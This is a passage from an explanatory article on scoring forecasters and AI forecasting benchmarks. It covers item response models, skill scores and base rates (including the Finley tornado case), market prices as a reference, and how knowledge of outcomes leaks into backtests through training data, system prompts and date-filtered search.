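θ is the pupil's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *slope*, which sets how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. For a pupil whose ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% with a slope of 1, 88% with a slope of 2 and 55% with a slope of 0.2. (Test designers call the slope "discrimination", but it is a property of a question, unlike the forecaster's discrimination defined earlier.) The model estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together.

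The two-way model has no slope, so it treats a forecaster's advantage as the same size on every question. In practice, the advantage varies. Murphy found that every method did no better than chance at predicting whether share prices would rise, while the best system scored 90.7 on the Brier Index on questions from the forecasting site Manifold. Suppose a good forecaster beats an average one by 0.08 on political questions and by nothing on share prices. Its estimated advantage is 0.016 if a fifth of its questions are about politics and 0.064 if four-fifths are, though its skill is the same. An item response model would give share-price questions a slope near zero, so the forecaster's estimated skill would depend almost entirely on the other questions.

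Bo, Budescu and colleagues, in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapted item response theory to probabilities and proper scoring rules and applied it to geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Their estimates of expertise correlated highly with the forecasters' Brier scores. Prophet Arena also ranks language models with an item response model, but its default is the Brier score, according to *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*.

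It is hard to find enough forecasters to estimate each question's slope and difficulty well. The estimates depend mainly on how many different forecasters answered the question, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that there are often few distinct language models compared with the number of questions. ForecastBench has hundreds of entries, but many are the same model with a different prompt and tend to make the same mistakes. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* found question parameters reasonably stable over a month in tests of human forecasters. But its sample was too small to estimate the slope, so the analysis fixed it at 1 for every question. With a fixed slope, the method can no longer deal with questions about share prices.

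A benchmark could estimate one slope per source instead of one per question. ForecastBench has nine sources, four for market questions and five for datasets, so it would need to estimate nine slopes from hundreds of thousands of forecasts, rather than several thousand slopes. Questions from the same source vary, so a single slope would be wrong for some of them. But it would stop share-price questions from diluting a forecaster's measured skill, and it would let the benchmark check the pass-through on each source separately.

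## How do base rates and reference forecasts change what a score means?

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts came true. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranged Finley's results in a table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
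|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published them, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley did know something about tornadoes, since one followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. He made 95 errors, and whether that looks good depends on the comparison. Always saying "no tornado" would have produced 51 errors, so he made 86% more. Issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random would have produced about 147, so he made 36% fewer. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives the same 36% as his improvement on chance.

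Gilbert proposed a measure that gives random guessing zero and a perfect record one. By chance alone, 100 tornado forecasts would have hit about 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes. He subtracted these lucky hits from Finley's 28, and also from the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both:

(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.22

Weather services still use this measure, now called the equitable threat score.

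Finley would have done better to forecast probabilities than yes or no. If he had said 28% wherever he forecast a tornado and 0.9% elsewhere, his Brier score would have been 0.0153. Forecasting the overall rate of 1.8% for every district would have scored 0.0179, so his forecasts would have reduced that error by 14%. These probabilities use frequencies that nobody knew until the season was over. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle reached the same 14% by a different method in 1885.

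### The skill score and its reference

The 14% is a *skill score*, the share of a reference forecast's error that a forecaster removes:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

Zero means the forecaster did no better than the reference, one means perfect foresight, and a negative score means that the reference did better.

The simplest reference an organiser can choose is a constant 50%, which assumes no knowledge. The base rate assumes that the scorer knows how often such events happen. Persistence predicts that things will stay as they are, for example that a swimmer who holds a world record today will still hold it next month. It is less useful for predicting whether a share price will rise or fall, because "no change" favours neither. The hurricane centre's CLIPER5 combines persistence with the record of past storms. For questions that people trade on, the reference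 can be the market price.

The choice of reference forecast can change whether a forecaster looks good or bad. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested small open models on 500 resolved market questions from ForecastBench, of which 15% resolved yes. The best model score was 0.159, from Qwen2.5-7B answering without any news. The market price scored better, at 0.074.

| Reference | Reference's Brier score | Qwen's skill | Market price's skill |
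|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Always 15% (the base rate) | 0.127 | −0.25 | 0.42 |
| Market price | 0.074 | −1.15 | 0 |

Qwen's error is a third lower than that of a forecaster who knows nothing, but higher than that of one who always says 15%. The 15% forecast has a small unfair advantage because Lu and Zhang took that figure from the outcomes. But the gap is wide, and even always guessing 25% would have scored about 0.138, which is still better than Qwen.

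A constant 50% forecast is an easy reference to beat when most questions have a likely answer. Bastani and colleagues used it in 2025 when they reported that superforecasters captured 68% of the possible improvement on ForecastBench and GPT-4.5 captured 60%. The figures are correct, but a forecaster who knew only the base rates would also have captured a good part of that improvement.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues against using skill scores at all, partly because forecasters usually can't achieve a skill of one. On a benchmark of share-price questions, the best possible forecaster might have a skill of 0.02 relative to always forecasting 50%, and a reader who expected scores near one would think it had failed.

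Wheatcroft's other main objection concerns the division. Suppose two forecasters of a quantity such as temperature are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors. The true skill of one against the other is zero, but the average skill score over N forecasts is:

1 − N/(N − 2)

The skill score's bias is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.04 for fifty. If the reference happens to do very well in a small sample, the denominator becomes tiny and the skill very negative, but a reference that does badly can't push the skill above one. Wheatcroft found a bias in the same direction for Brier scores in a simulation. Subtracting one average score from the other avoids this bias, which supports ForecastBench's choice to subtract the market's error.

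### Two islands

Doolittle's deeper objection to Finley's 96.6% was that it averaged over classes of forecast that had little in common. He thought that removing chance hits from such an average "merely renders [its] worthlessness less apparent". A skill score can have the same flaw when the base rate differs between parts of the sample.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where a forecaster can do no better than know the local climate. Each island's daily maximum temperature varies at random around a fixed average, +α on one and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of temperatures and, for each day, drew 100 more temperatures at random from the same island's climate. The forecast probability of a temperature above zero was the share of those 100 draws above zero. This forecast has no information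 about the particular day beyond the island's climate, so its skill should be zero.

They then calculated skill in the usual way, with both islands in one sample, and found that it was positive and rose as the islands' climates moved apart. The reason is easiest to see when α is about 1.28. The temperature is then above zero on 90% of days on the warm island and 10% on the cold one. Forecasting those rates scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on both islands. Over the two islands together, the event happens half the time, so the pooled reference says 50% every day and scores 0.25:

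skill = 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64

On each island separately, the reference also scores 0.09, so the skill is zero. The skill of 0.64 comes entirely from telling the islands apart.

Pooling also makes good forecasters harder to tell from useless ones. Suppose a forecaster learns to predict the weather a little and cuts their error to 0.06 on both islands. Their skill on each island rises from 0 to 0.33, but their pooled skill rises only from 0.64 to 0.76.

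Hamill and Juras's second example shows that pooling also changes how much each place counts. The event is now a temperature above 2, and temperatures on both islands average zero. Forecasts for the first island are worthless, and forecasts for the second have a correlation of 0.9 with what happens. When the two climates are equally variable, the event is rare on both islands. Gilbert's measure is then about 0 for the first island, 0.42 for the second and 0.19 for the two pooled, which is close to the average of the two islands' scores. When the second island's temperatures vary three times as much, the event happens there on 26% of days. The second island's score rises only to 0.53, but the pooled score rises to 0.50, well above the average of 0.27, because more than 98% of the correct forecasts of the event are now for the second island.

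Pooling locations with different base rates raises the score substantially in real weather forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day at locations across the contiguous United States. When they put every location in one table, Gilbert's measure was 0.415. Most individual locations scored well below that, especially in the dry northwestern Great Plains. When they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results, they got about 0.28.

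They suggest two ways to keep a single summary number without the false skill. A scorer can use each group's own base rate as its reference, add up the errors across groups, and compute one skill score from the totals. Or the scorer can compute a skill score for each group and average them, weighted by group size. Both methods give zero skill in the first example. Only the second method corrects the second example, because adding up errors still gives more weight to groups whose outcomes are more uncertain.

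Another remedy is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for instance by asking whether the temperature will exceed the local median. Hamill and Juras concede that this may not answer the question the researcher cared about. Whatever the scoring method, they advise first checking that it gives zero skill to forecasts that only state the base rate, a quick test that any benchmark could run.

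### Rare events and coin tosses in one benchmark

A forecasting benchmark mixes questions about unlikely events with questions that are close to even. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each kind, where the unlikely events have a 5% chance and the others 50%. A forecaster who knows only these rates has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.149. Using the pooled base rate of 27.5% for every question scores 0.199. So just knowing which group each question belongs to gives a skill score of 0.25 relative to the pooled base rate.

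That knowledge may be a real achievement, unlike knowledge of the islands' climates. A forecaster needs no judgment to see that a templated share-price question is close to a coin toss, but needs some to recognise that a particular rebel offensive is a long shot. Scoring against a pooled reference gives credit for both.

Paleka and colleagues compare two specialists. One predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate on the other questions, for an average error of 0.125. The other knows only the base rate on rare events but cuts the error on even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second specialist looks clearly better, although predicting rare events perfectly is extraordinary. Even perfect forecasts of the rare events can't close the gap, because they remove only 0.0475 of error on those questions.

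Hamill and Juras's two remedies disagree about who is ahead:

| Method | Rare-event specialist | Even-odds specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Skill against the pooled rate | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Skill against each group's rate, errors added first | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Average of the two groups' skills | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The last row puts the rare-event specialist first because it values a perfect record on rare events as much as a perfect record on coin tosses. Someone who insures against disasters might agree with that weighting, but a trader in sports markets probably wouldn't. The logarithmic score falls in between. If the even-odds specialist reaches 0.15 by giving calibrated forecasts of 82% or 18%, the two specialists nearly tie, with average logarithmic penalties of 0.347 for the rare-event specialist and 0.338 for the even-odds specialist.

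Averaging skill scores across groups is risky with so few rare events. With 50 questions at 5%, there is about a one in 13 chance that none of the events happens. The reference then scores 0.0025. A forecaster who gave every question 1% would have a skill of 0.96, and one who gave every question 10% would have a skill of −3. Either result could have come from someone who knew nothing. Organisers who want to reward foresight about rare events need hundreds of such questions, or they should leave that group's result out of the summary.

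Raw scores from different benchmarks are also misleading to compare when the mix of questions differs. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saves what web search services return for open prediction-market questions, then gives the saved results to language models once the outcomes are known. On its first questions, which opened in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.217, a larger error than the 0.159 of the far smaller Qwen model on ForecastBench questions. But Tao and colleagues dropped every market priced below 10% or above 90%, and 46.5% of their questions resolved yes, so the base rate scores 0.249. GPT-5.6 Terra therefore has a skill of 0.13 relative to the base rate, compared with −0.25 for Qwen on its own set.

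Redefining the event could work for dataset questions, which already compare a series with its own past. In one ForecastBench template, forecasters predict whether a country will have more riots in the next 30 days than its 30-day average over the past 360 days. A few months with very many riots tend to pull the average above the median, so the answer will usually be no. Replacing the average with the median would bring the base rate close to 50% in every country, unless riots were becoming more or less common.

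### Setting a base rate for something that happens once

Finley's districts had a tornado record, but a question such as "Will this government fall by June?" has no record of its own, so the scorer must choose a *reference class*, a group of similar cases whose record can be used instead. Suppose that in a typical half-year, 5% of all governments fall, as do 15% of minority governments and 60% of governments that have just lost a budget vote. This government belongs to all three groups. A forecaster gives it a 40% chance of falling by June, and it falls.

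| Reference class | Base rate | Reference's error | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All governments | 5% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Minority governments | 15% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Governments that lost a budget vote | 60% | 0.16 | −1.25 |

In Allan Murphy's account of the Finley affair, a critic named Hazen raised a version of this problem in 1887. He pointed out that the chance of a tornado on any day of the year is quite different from the chance on the 50 or so special days when tornadoes are very likely. A forecaster scored against the yearly rate gets credit for recognising a special day, but one scored against the special-day rate has to provide further information to get any credit.

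The narrowest reference class usually gives the best estimate, but choosing it requires much of the judgment that the benchmark is supposed to test, and at some point the reference becomes another forecaster. For a benchmark, a crude reference that follows one published rule for every question is more useful than a more refined one chosen case by case. One workable rule is to take past questions with the same source, type and horizon, and use the share that resolved yes.

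Base rates vary a lot between question sets. They were 15% in Lu and Zhang's sample, 29% among the questions that Bosse and colleagues' AI agents wrote, and 46.5% in ForecastGym. Always forecasting the base rate would give Brier scores of 0.127, 0.206 and 0.249 respectively, so a score of 0.20 is poor on the first set, about level with the base rate forecast on the second, and respectable on the third.

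The base rate should come from rounds before the one under test, and those rounds should all have closed, because questions that resolve early lean towards yes. H. H. Clayton objected in 1889 that Gilbert's measure took its frequencies from the same period as the forecasts instead of the historical record. A base rate from the test period is calculated from the same outcomes it is scored on. With ten questions in a group, its error is on average 10% lower than that of a forecaster who knew the true rate, so that forecaster would seem to have negative skill. With 100 questions, the advantage shrinks to 1%.

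A language model could also estimate the base rate of a question's reference class. Tao and colleagues have a model write a search query for each question about how often similar events occur, then give the results to the forecasters as evidence. Organisers could use the same step to produce a reference probability, which they would have to fix before the outcome and publish. Its quality would depend on the model, so changing models partway through the benchmark would change what a given skill score meant.

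A skill score for one question is unreliable even with a good reference class. If the government in the example survives, the forecaster's error is 0.16 and the 5% reference's error is 0.0025, for a skill of −63. Skill should be calculated from the forecaster's and the reference's average errors over many questions.

### The market price as the reference

Using a market price as the reference avoids having to choose a reference class, because traders have already done so. The price also reflects the day's news, so it is much harder to beat than a base rate. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, while the market price on the day forecasts were due scored 0.100. The superforecasters therefore have a skill of 0.67 against a constant 50% forecast but only 0.17 against the market.

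GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the ten-day-old market prices in its prompt. Some other entries stay almost as close to the market. Of the 531 sets of forecasts that Dominus examined, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine of those were above 0.99.

A high correlation with market prices doesn't prove copying. Some of these forecasters may have looked up a live price, and a forecaster with good information would land near the price on many questions. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster will be close to the market.

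A more useful figure is the score that pure copying would earn. Dominus worked it out for August 2026 in two steps. Someone who submitted the price on the due date would have exactly the market's average error, 0.0769, which is 72.3 on the Forecasting Research Institute's Brier Index. But the price in the prompt was ten days older and slightly less accurate. On the 3,175 questions where Dominus had both prices, the older one's error was larger by 0.0076. Adding that gives:

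100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.9

Submitting the number given in the prompt would have scored 70.9 on the tournament board. Of the 273 entries, 204 (about three-quarters) scored at or below that. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it, and Cassi, the best AI entry, scored 5.7 above. This baseline, like every market score on the board, changes as more questions resolve.

### Did anyone beat the price?

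Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions against the market, using a bootstrap with 2,000 resamples. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Dominus says the 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, which is slightly too harsh. The test compared them with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would have trailed the newer one by about 0.0076, and with enough questions it might have failed the test too. The finding is still bad for most of the field, because tournament entrants can search the web and could have found the newer price.

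Without the correction, two forecasters would have passed as better than the market. Cassi's error was 0.022 lower than the market's (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.035). Chance alone could explain both results, since about two of the 90 entries not clearly worse than the market would pass the uncorrected test even if none had any advantage.

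Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve the uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned their title in earlier tournaments, but weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi in July because it was near the top of the same leaderboard, and most of the questions that had resolved by August must already have counted towards that result. A test on questions that resolved later would avoid this overlap.

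ForecastBench runs its baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus found that 29 of 30 such runs scored better with the price. The median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Simply copying the price scores 70.9, so the models' changes to the price made the forecasts worse on average. The models had no search tools or news, so the comparison is weak evidence about agents that can look things up.

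ForecastGym tested models that did have news, and hid the price from them. It covers 144 settled questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on events. Tao and colleagues' November 2026 results give these Brier scores for the last forecast before each event:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
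| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

Every model that Tao and colleagues ranked scored significantly worse than the market over the whole period. They didn't rank GPT-6.1 Sol because it came out after the questions had settled. Even if a model scores worse than the market, its forecasts can contain information that the price lacks, in which case mixing the two should beat the price alone. Tao and colleagues tested this by mixing the average forecast of their four main models with the market price. The mix scored 0.189 with half the weight on the models and 0.179 with a fifth. Both were worse than the market's 0.176, although the second gap is too small to mean much.

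Trading is another test of the same idea, because a forecaster that is usually wrong could still profit if it could tell when the market was wrong. Tao and colleagues simulated a rule that staked one dollar whenever a model's forecast differed from the quoted price by more than five points. Selling at the next collection time, two days later, lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar staked, because prices tended to move away from the models' forecasts. Holding until the questions settled lost about 4 to 6 cents per dollar, though the intervals included a profit.

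When Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the quotes and could make its own trades, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market and almost never changed sides. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. ForecastBench's paired runs showed the same pattern, though Gemini 3.8 Flash is a newer model and had news to read.

Traders could look anywhere for information, while the models saw only saved search results. On ordinary sports bets, such as who would win a match, the models were within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of the gap came from questions on other subjects, including album sales and awards. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, but the market probability of more than 50,000 was 99%. The album sold 61,000. Part of the market's lead therefore comes from information the models didn't have.

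### Should forecasters see the price?

If a benchmark scores forecasters against the market price, copying that price earns no credit. Paleka and colleagues argue that organisers can then show systems the price. They point out that human forecasters on trading sites also see the current price and have a reason to try to improve on it. They propose measuring each system's advantage over the crowd and giving systems past prices even in backtests.

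ForecastBench's human participants had the market price. Dominus found it attached to all 90 of their market questions, and some superforecasters mentioned it in their reasons. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Hiding it from the models would have given the humans an advantage. People who use a language model to forecast an event with a public price would normally have that price too, and would want to know whether the model could improve on it.

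Keeping market prices from a model is also difficult. Many questions stay open for years, so forum posts and price histories can end up in training data. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold market on whether an AI would win a bronze medal or better at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. Two models with similar training cutoffs may have learned different amounts of this information, and a model with a search tool can search for the market. Showing every model the same price at least makes this advantage equal.

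The argument for hiding the market price is that most decisions have no market that forecasts them. A company wondering whether a supplier will go bankrupt, or a charity planning for a flood, needs a forecaster that can work without a price. A model that can slightly improve on a good price may be poor at this. Bastani and colleagues similarly say that copying the price works but tells us little about a model's underlying abilities. On market questions, their version without prices showed faster progress, 0.036 Brier points a year compared with 0.015 when prices were shown, because models that copy the price have little room left to improve.

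Showing systems the market price is right for testing whether they can improve on a market, and hiding it is right for testing whether they can replace one. ForecastBench has run both kinds of test, but once its baseline board closes, only its dataset questions will test forecasting without a market, and they mostly follow a few templates. That leaves a gap in one-off political and scientific events, where unaided judgment would be most useful and where copying a market price best hides a lack of judgment. Organisers could fill the gap by writing their own questions on subjects that no market covers, but they would then have no market as a reference and would have to set base rates for events that happen once.

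## How does knowledge of the outcome leak into a test?

A model that scores better than the market may be a good forecaster, or it may have seen the result. A live benchmark rules out the second explanation, but a backtest can't do so as easily. A model can learn the outcome from its training data, from text that its developer adds to each conversation, or from search results. It can also infer the answer from a question's early resolution, as described earlier. Evaluators who already know the answers can also leak them through the choices they make.

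### Training data and system prompts

Most backtests use questions that resolved after the model's stated training cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish this date to tell users when answers may become unreliable. The date may cover only the main phase of training, and the examples of preferred answers that developers collect later can contain newer information.

Their example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024. The model gave its cutoff as October 2023, which matched OpenAI's documentation, and reported no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, to say that its cutoff was November 2023, the model gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November, which was not made public until 8 November. They concede that this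 isn't proof, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

A model's stated cutoff can differ from the date when its knowledge starts to decline. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asks models about dated events and looks for the point at which their answers get worse. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that point was September 2023. OpenAI's stated cutoff was in mid-2024, and the cutoff the model reported was September 2021. The months after an early drop may still be unsafe for a backtest, because the training data may include some events from them.

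Researchers don't even agree on a model's stated cutoff date. For gpt-oss-120b, *LLMLagBench* gives July 2024, *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 June 2024, and *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 January 2024. Other models have no official date. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3 for its cutoff and got inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024, so they used its release date, April 2025, instead.

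The release date is the safest choice because a model's weights normally don't change afterwards, but it leaves fewer questions to test on. Forecast-Dojo lists a cutoff of May 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while OracleProto admits only questions from 4 February 2026 onwards for the same model. Using the later date excludes about nine months of questions.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably either. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test of what models know about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites an earlier finding that prompts giving models an earlier knowledge cutoff suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19% of cases. That finding was for models answering without step-by-step reasoning.

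Leaks are hard to detect because a model may not use what it has learned about an event when it answers a question. Models that have learned about the Vietnamese reform often still answer with the old place names unless the question mentions the reform. An evaluator who checks for leakage by asking a plain question about a recent event may therefore wrongly conclude that the model has no information about it. Murphy searched a forecasting program's written reasoning for facts from after the forecast date, but notes that finding none can't rule out leakage.

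System prompts can also reveal outcomes. When Claude's stated cutoff was November 2024, the system prompt for its consumer app reportedly included the news that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Evaluators can avoid this by using the model without the app's prompt. If they test the app, they can't rely on its release date to rule out leaks, because the company can edit the prompt at any time.

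### Search results from the future

A forecaster with web search can learn the outcome from a single page written after the event. Most backtests try to prevent this with the search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They set each filter to the day the question opened, collected around 100 pages per question, and had a language model judge whether each page contained information from after that day.

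About a third of the pages leaked information about the outcome. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had a page that gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The judge's ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a checked sample, and most disagreements were between adjacent severity grades.

Pages leaked outcomes in several ways. A 2021 question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017 and updated through 2023, and an otherwise harmless 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about whether another country would join NATO, a page marked as last updated in 2020 described Finland joining in 2023. A page can also leak an outcome by leaving something out. A timeline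 of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 that mentions no war nearly answers a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that gave the answer. gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any documents, 0.242 with only the leak-free pages, and 0.108 with the pages containing major leaks. Nearly all the benefit of search on these questions came from leaks. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose these 93 for having a leak.

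Removing the leaking pages afterwards helps, but it can introduce another bias. Paleka and colleagues note that an article removed because of a later update may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. That version might have misled someone forecasting at the time, but the model in the backtest never has access to it.

The order of search results can leak the outcome even when the pages themselves contain no later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got pages about US politics, though the date had little to do with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently. They suspect that today's ranking reflects what later became important, although they can't see inside the search engine. Ranking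 pages by matching words, or with a model trained before the forecast date, would avoid this but may find worse evidence.

Tao and colleagues measured the whole effect using the search results they had saved for ForecastGym. After 60 of its questions had resolved, they reran the searches on Tavily, Exa and Serper, three web search services for software developers, using each service's date filter. They then gave both sets of results to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

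| Evidence | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, searched afterwards with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The scores of 0.137 and 0.080 would have beaten the market price, which scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 questions. The live results are above 0% mainly because of false alarms from the AI judge and outcomes that were already public when Tao and colleagues searched, such as a review score that had already passed its threshold.

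Page dates are too unreliable for any filter to prevent these leaks. Only 37% of the documents in ForecastGym had a date, and 7% of those were dated later than the day Tao and colleagues retrieved them. These were typically match previews that carried the date of the match, and the site would later overwrite them with the result.

### Artificial skill

Climate scientists also test forecasting systems on past years, in tests called hindcasts. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *artificial skill* for hindcast skill that a real forecast could not have, for example because the hindcast used data from after the forecast began. Its example is forecasts of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific.

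A climate model drifts towards its own typical climate as a forecast runs on, so scientists estimate its average error and subtract it. The result depends on which years they use for the estimate. Suppose a model ran 0.5 degrees too warm in 1982–1998 and 0.8 degrees too warm in 1999–2016. A forecaster in the later period could have subtracted only the 0.5 degrees known at the time, which would leave the forecasts 0.3 degrees too warm on average. A scientist looking back can subtract the full 0.8 and remove the average error. Hindsight wouldn't improve the forecasts of a rival model that was 0.5 degrees too warm throughout, so it can change which model ranks higher.

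Risbey and colleagues compared a group of climate models with a simple statistical formula on 1999–2016. When they corrected the models using only earlier years, some were about as good as the formula three months ahead and the rest were slightly worse. When they corrected them using the test years themselves, nearly all matched the formula. A common compromise leaves out only the period around each forecast and uses all the other years. Many climate scientists regard this as best practice, but Risbey and colleagues class it as unfair because it uses data from after the forecast.

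The same thing happens when someone adjusts a language model's probabilities, or chooses between prompts, using the questions in the test. Murphy's program combines several attempts at each question, and Murphy tuned how far to pull the result towards 50% by leaving out one question at a time. That is unfair by the climate scientists' standard, because the remaining questions include later outcomes. It did no harm here, because the tuned setting did not pull the forecasts at all.

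The way questions are chosen can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-market questions that people had discussed on Reddit beforehand. To select them, a language model that knew each outcome searched the Reddit archive. It gave a question two points for every strong piece of evidence for the side that won and took one point off for evidence against it. The benchmark kept only questions rated as having strong evidence. This favours questions on which the Reddit discussion pointed the right way, so searching Reddit probably looks more useful in this test than it would be to someone who doesn't know which questions those are.

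Forecast-Dojo also used outcomes to select its events. One filter dropped events on which the market had been nearly certain of the right answer, but not those on which it had been nearly certain of a wrong one, which makes the market look less accurate than it was. A second filter favoured events on which the price moved towards the right answer, which makes the market's forecasts appear to improve more over time. The two filters removed 45 of the 423 test events that had passed the earlier checks, and their net effect on the market's score is unclear.

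Questions written after the event can also contain the answer. Chandak and colleagues generated about 157,000 questions from news articles, had a language model rewrite phrases that gave the answer away, and then discarded about 6,800 that still contained it. A model trained on questions that hadn't gone through these steps got worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for such phrases.

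### Benchmarks that replay the past

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to recreate what a forecaster could have known on a past date. They differ mainly in where the evidence comes from.

| Benchmark | Questions in the test | What the model can read | Protection against leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | 216 from Polymarket | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | Checks the creation time of every item it returns |
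| Forecast-Dojo | 230 events from Polymarket, each forecast on at least three dates | 18.8 million news articles | Filters articles by date and removes events with visible leaks |
| OracleProto | 300 resolved multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions | The live web, through a date filter | A second model screens each result; 1.37% of those it passed still leaked |
| ForecastGym | 150 from Polymarket and Kalshi | 131,000 search results recorded while the questions were open | Uses only results collected before the outcome |

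The Reddit archive is the cleanest of the reconstructed sources because each post has an exact creation time and the archive doesn't change when someone edits a post later. News is harder to date. Forecast-Dojo uses an article's publication time for 59% of its articles, its modification time for 28%, and the time its source archive collected the page for the other 13%. An article that a newspaper updated between publication and collection can therefore contain facts newer than its date. Using the collection time for every article would prevent this, but it would make some news available a little late.

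OracleProto reports the best-checked figure for leakage that remains after filtering, 1.37%. A language model flagged 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter. People confirmed that all 137 were leaks and found none in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results.

Even a small share of leaking search results can affect many questions, because a forecaster reads many results for each one. In Murphy's backtest, a second model flagged 21 of the 1,377 results the program saw (1.5%) as leaks. Those 21 appeared in searches for 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which the program had searched the web. People did not check these flags, and some were wrong. Murphy's filter had also removed 577 harmless results along with 320 leaks, so the program had less evidence than a live forecaster would have had.

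OracleProto also measured how much the screening changes scores. Four models answered the same 300 questions without search, with date-filtered search, and with date-filtered search whose results were also screened. Scores run from 0 to 100 and mostly count correct answers. Search with both protections raised scores by 11 to 19 points over no search. Removing the screening raised them by another 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points that separated the best and worst of the benchmark's 27 model configurations. Not all of that second gain is leakage, because the screening removed more than half of the search results, including legitimate ones such as schedules of future events.

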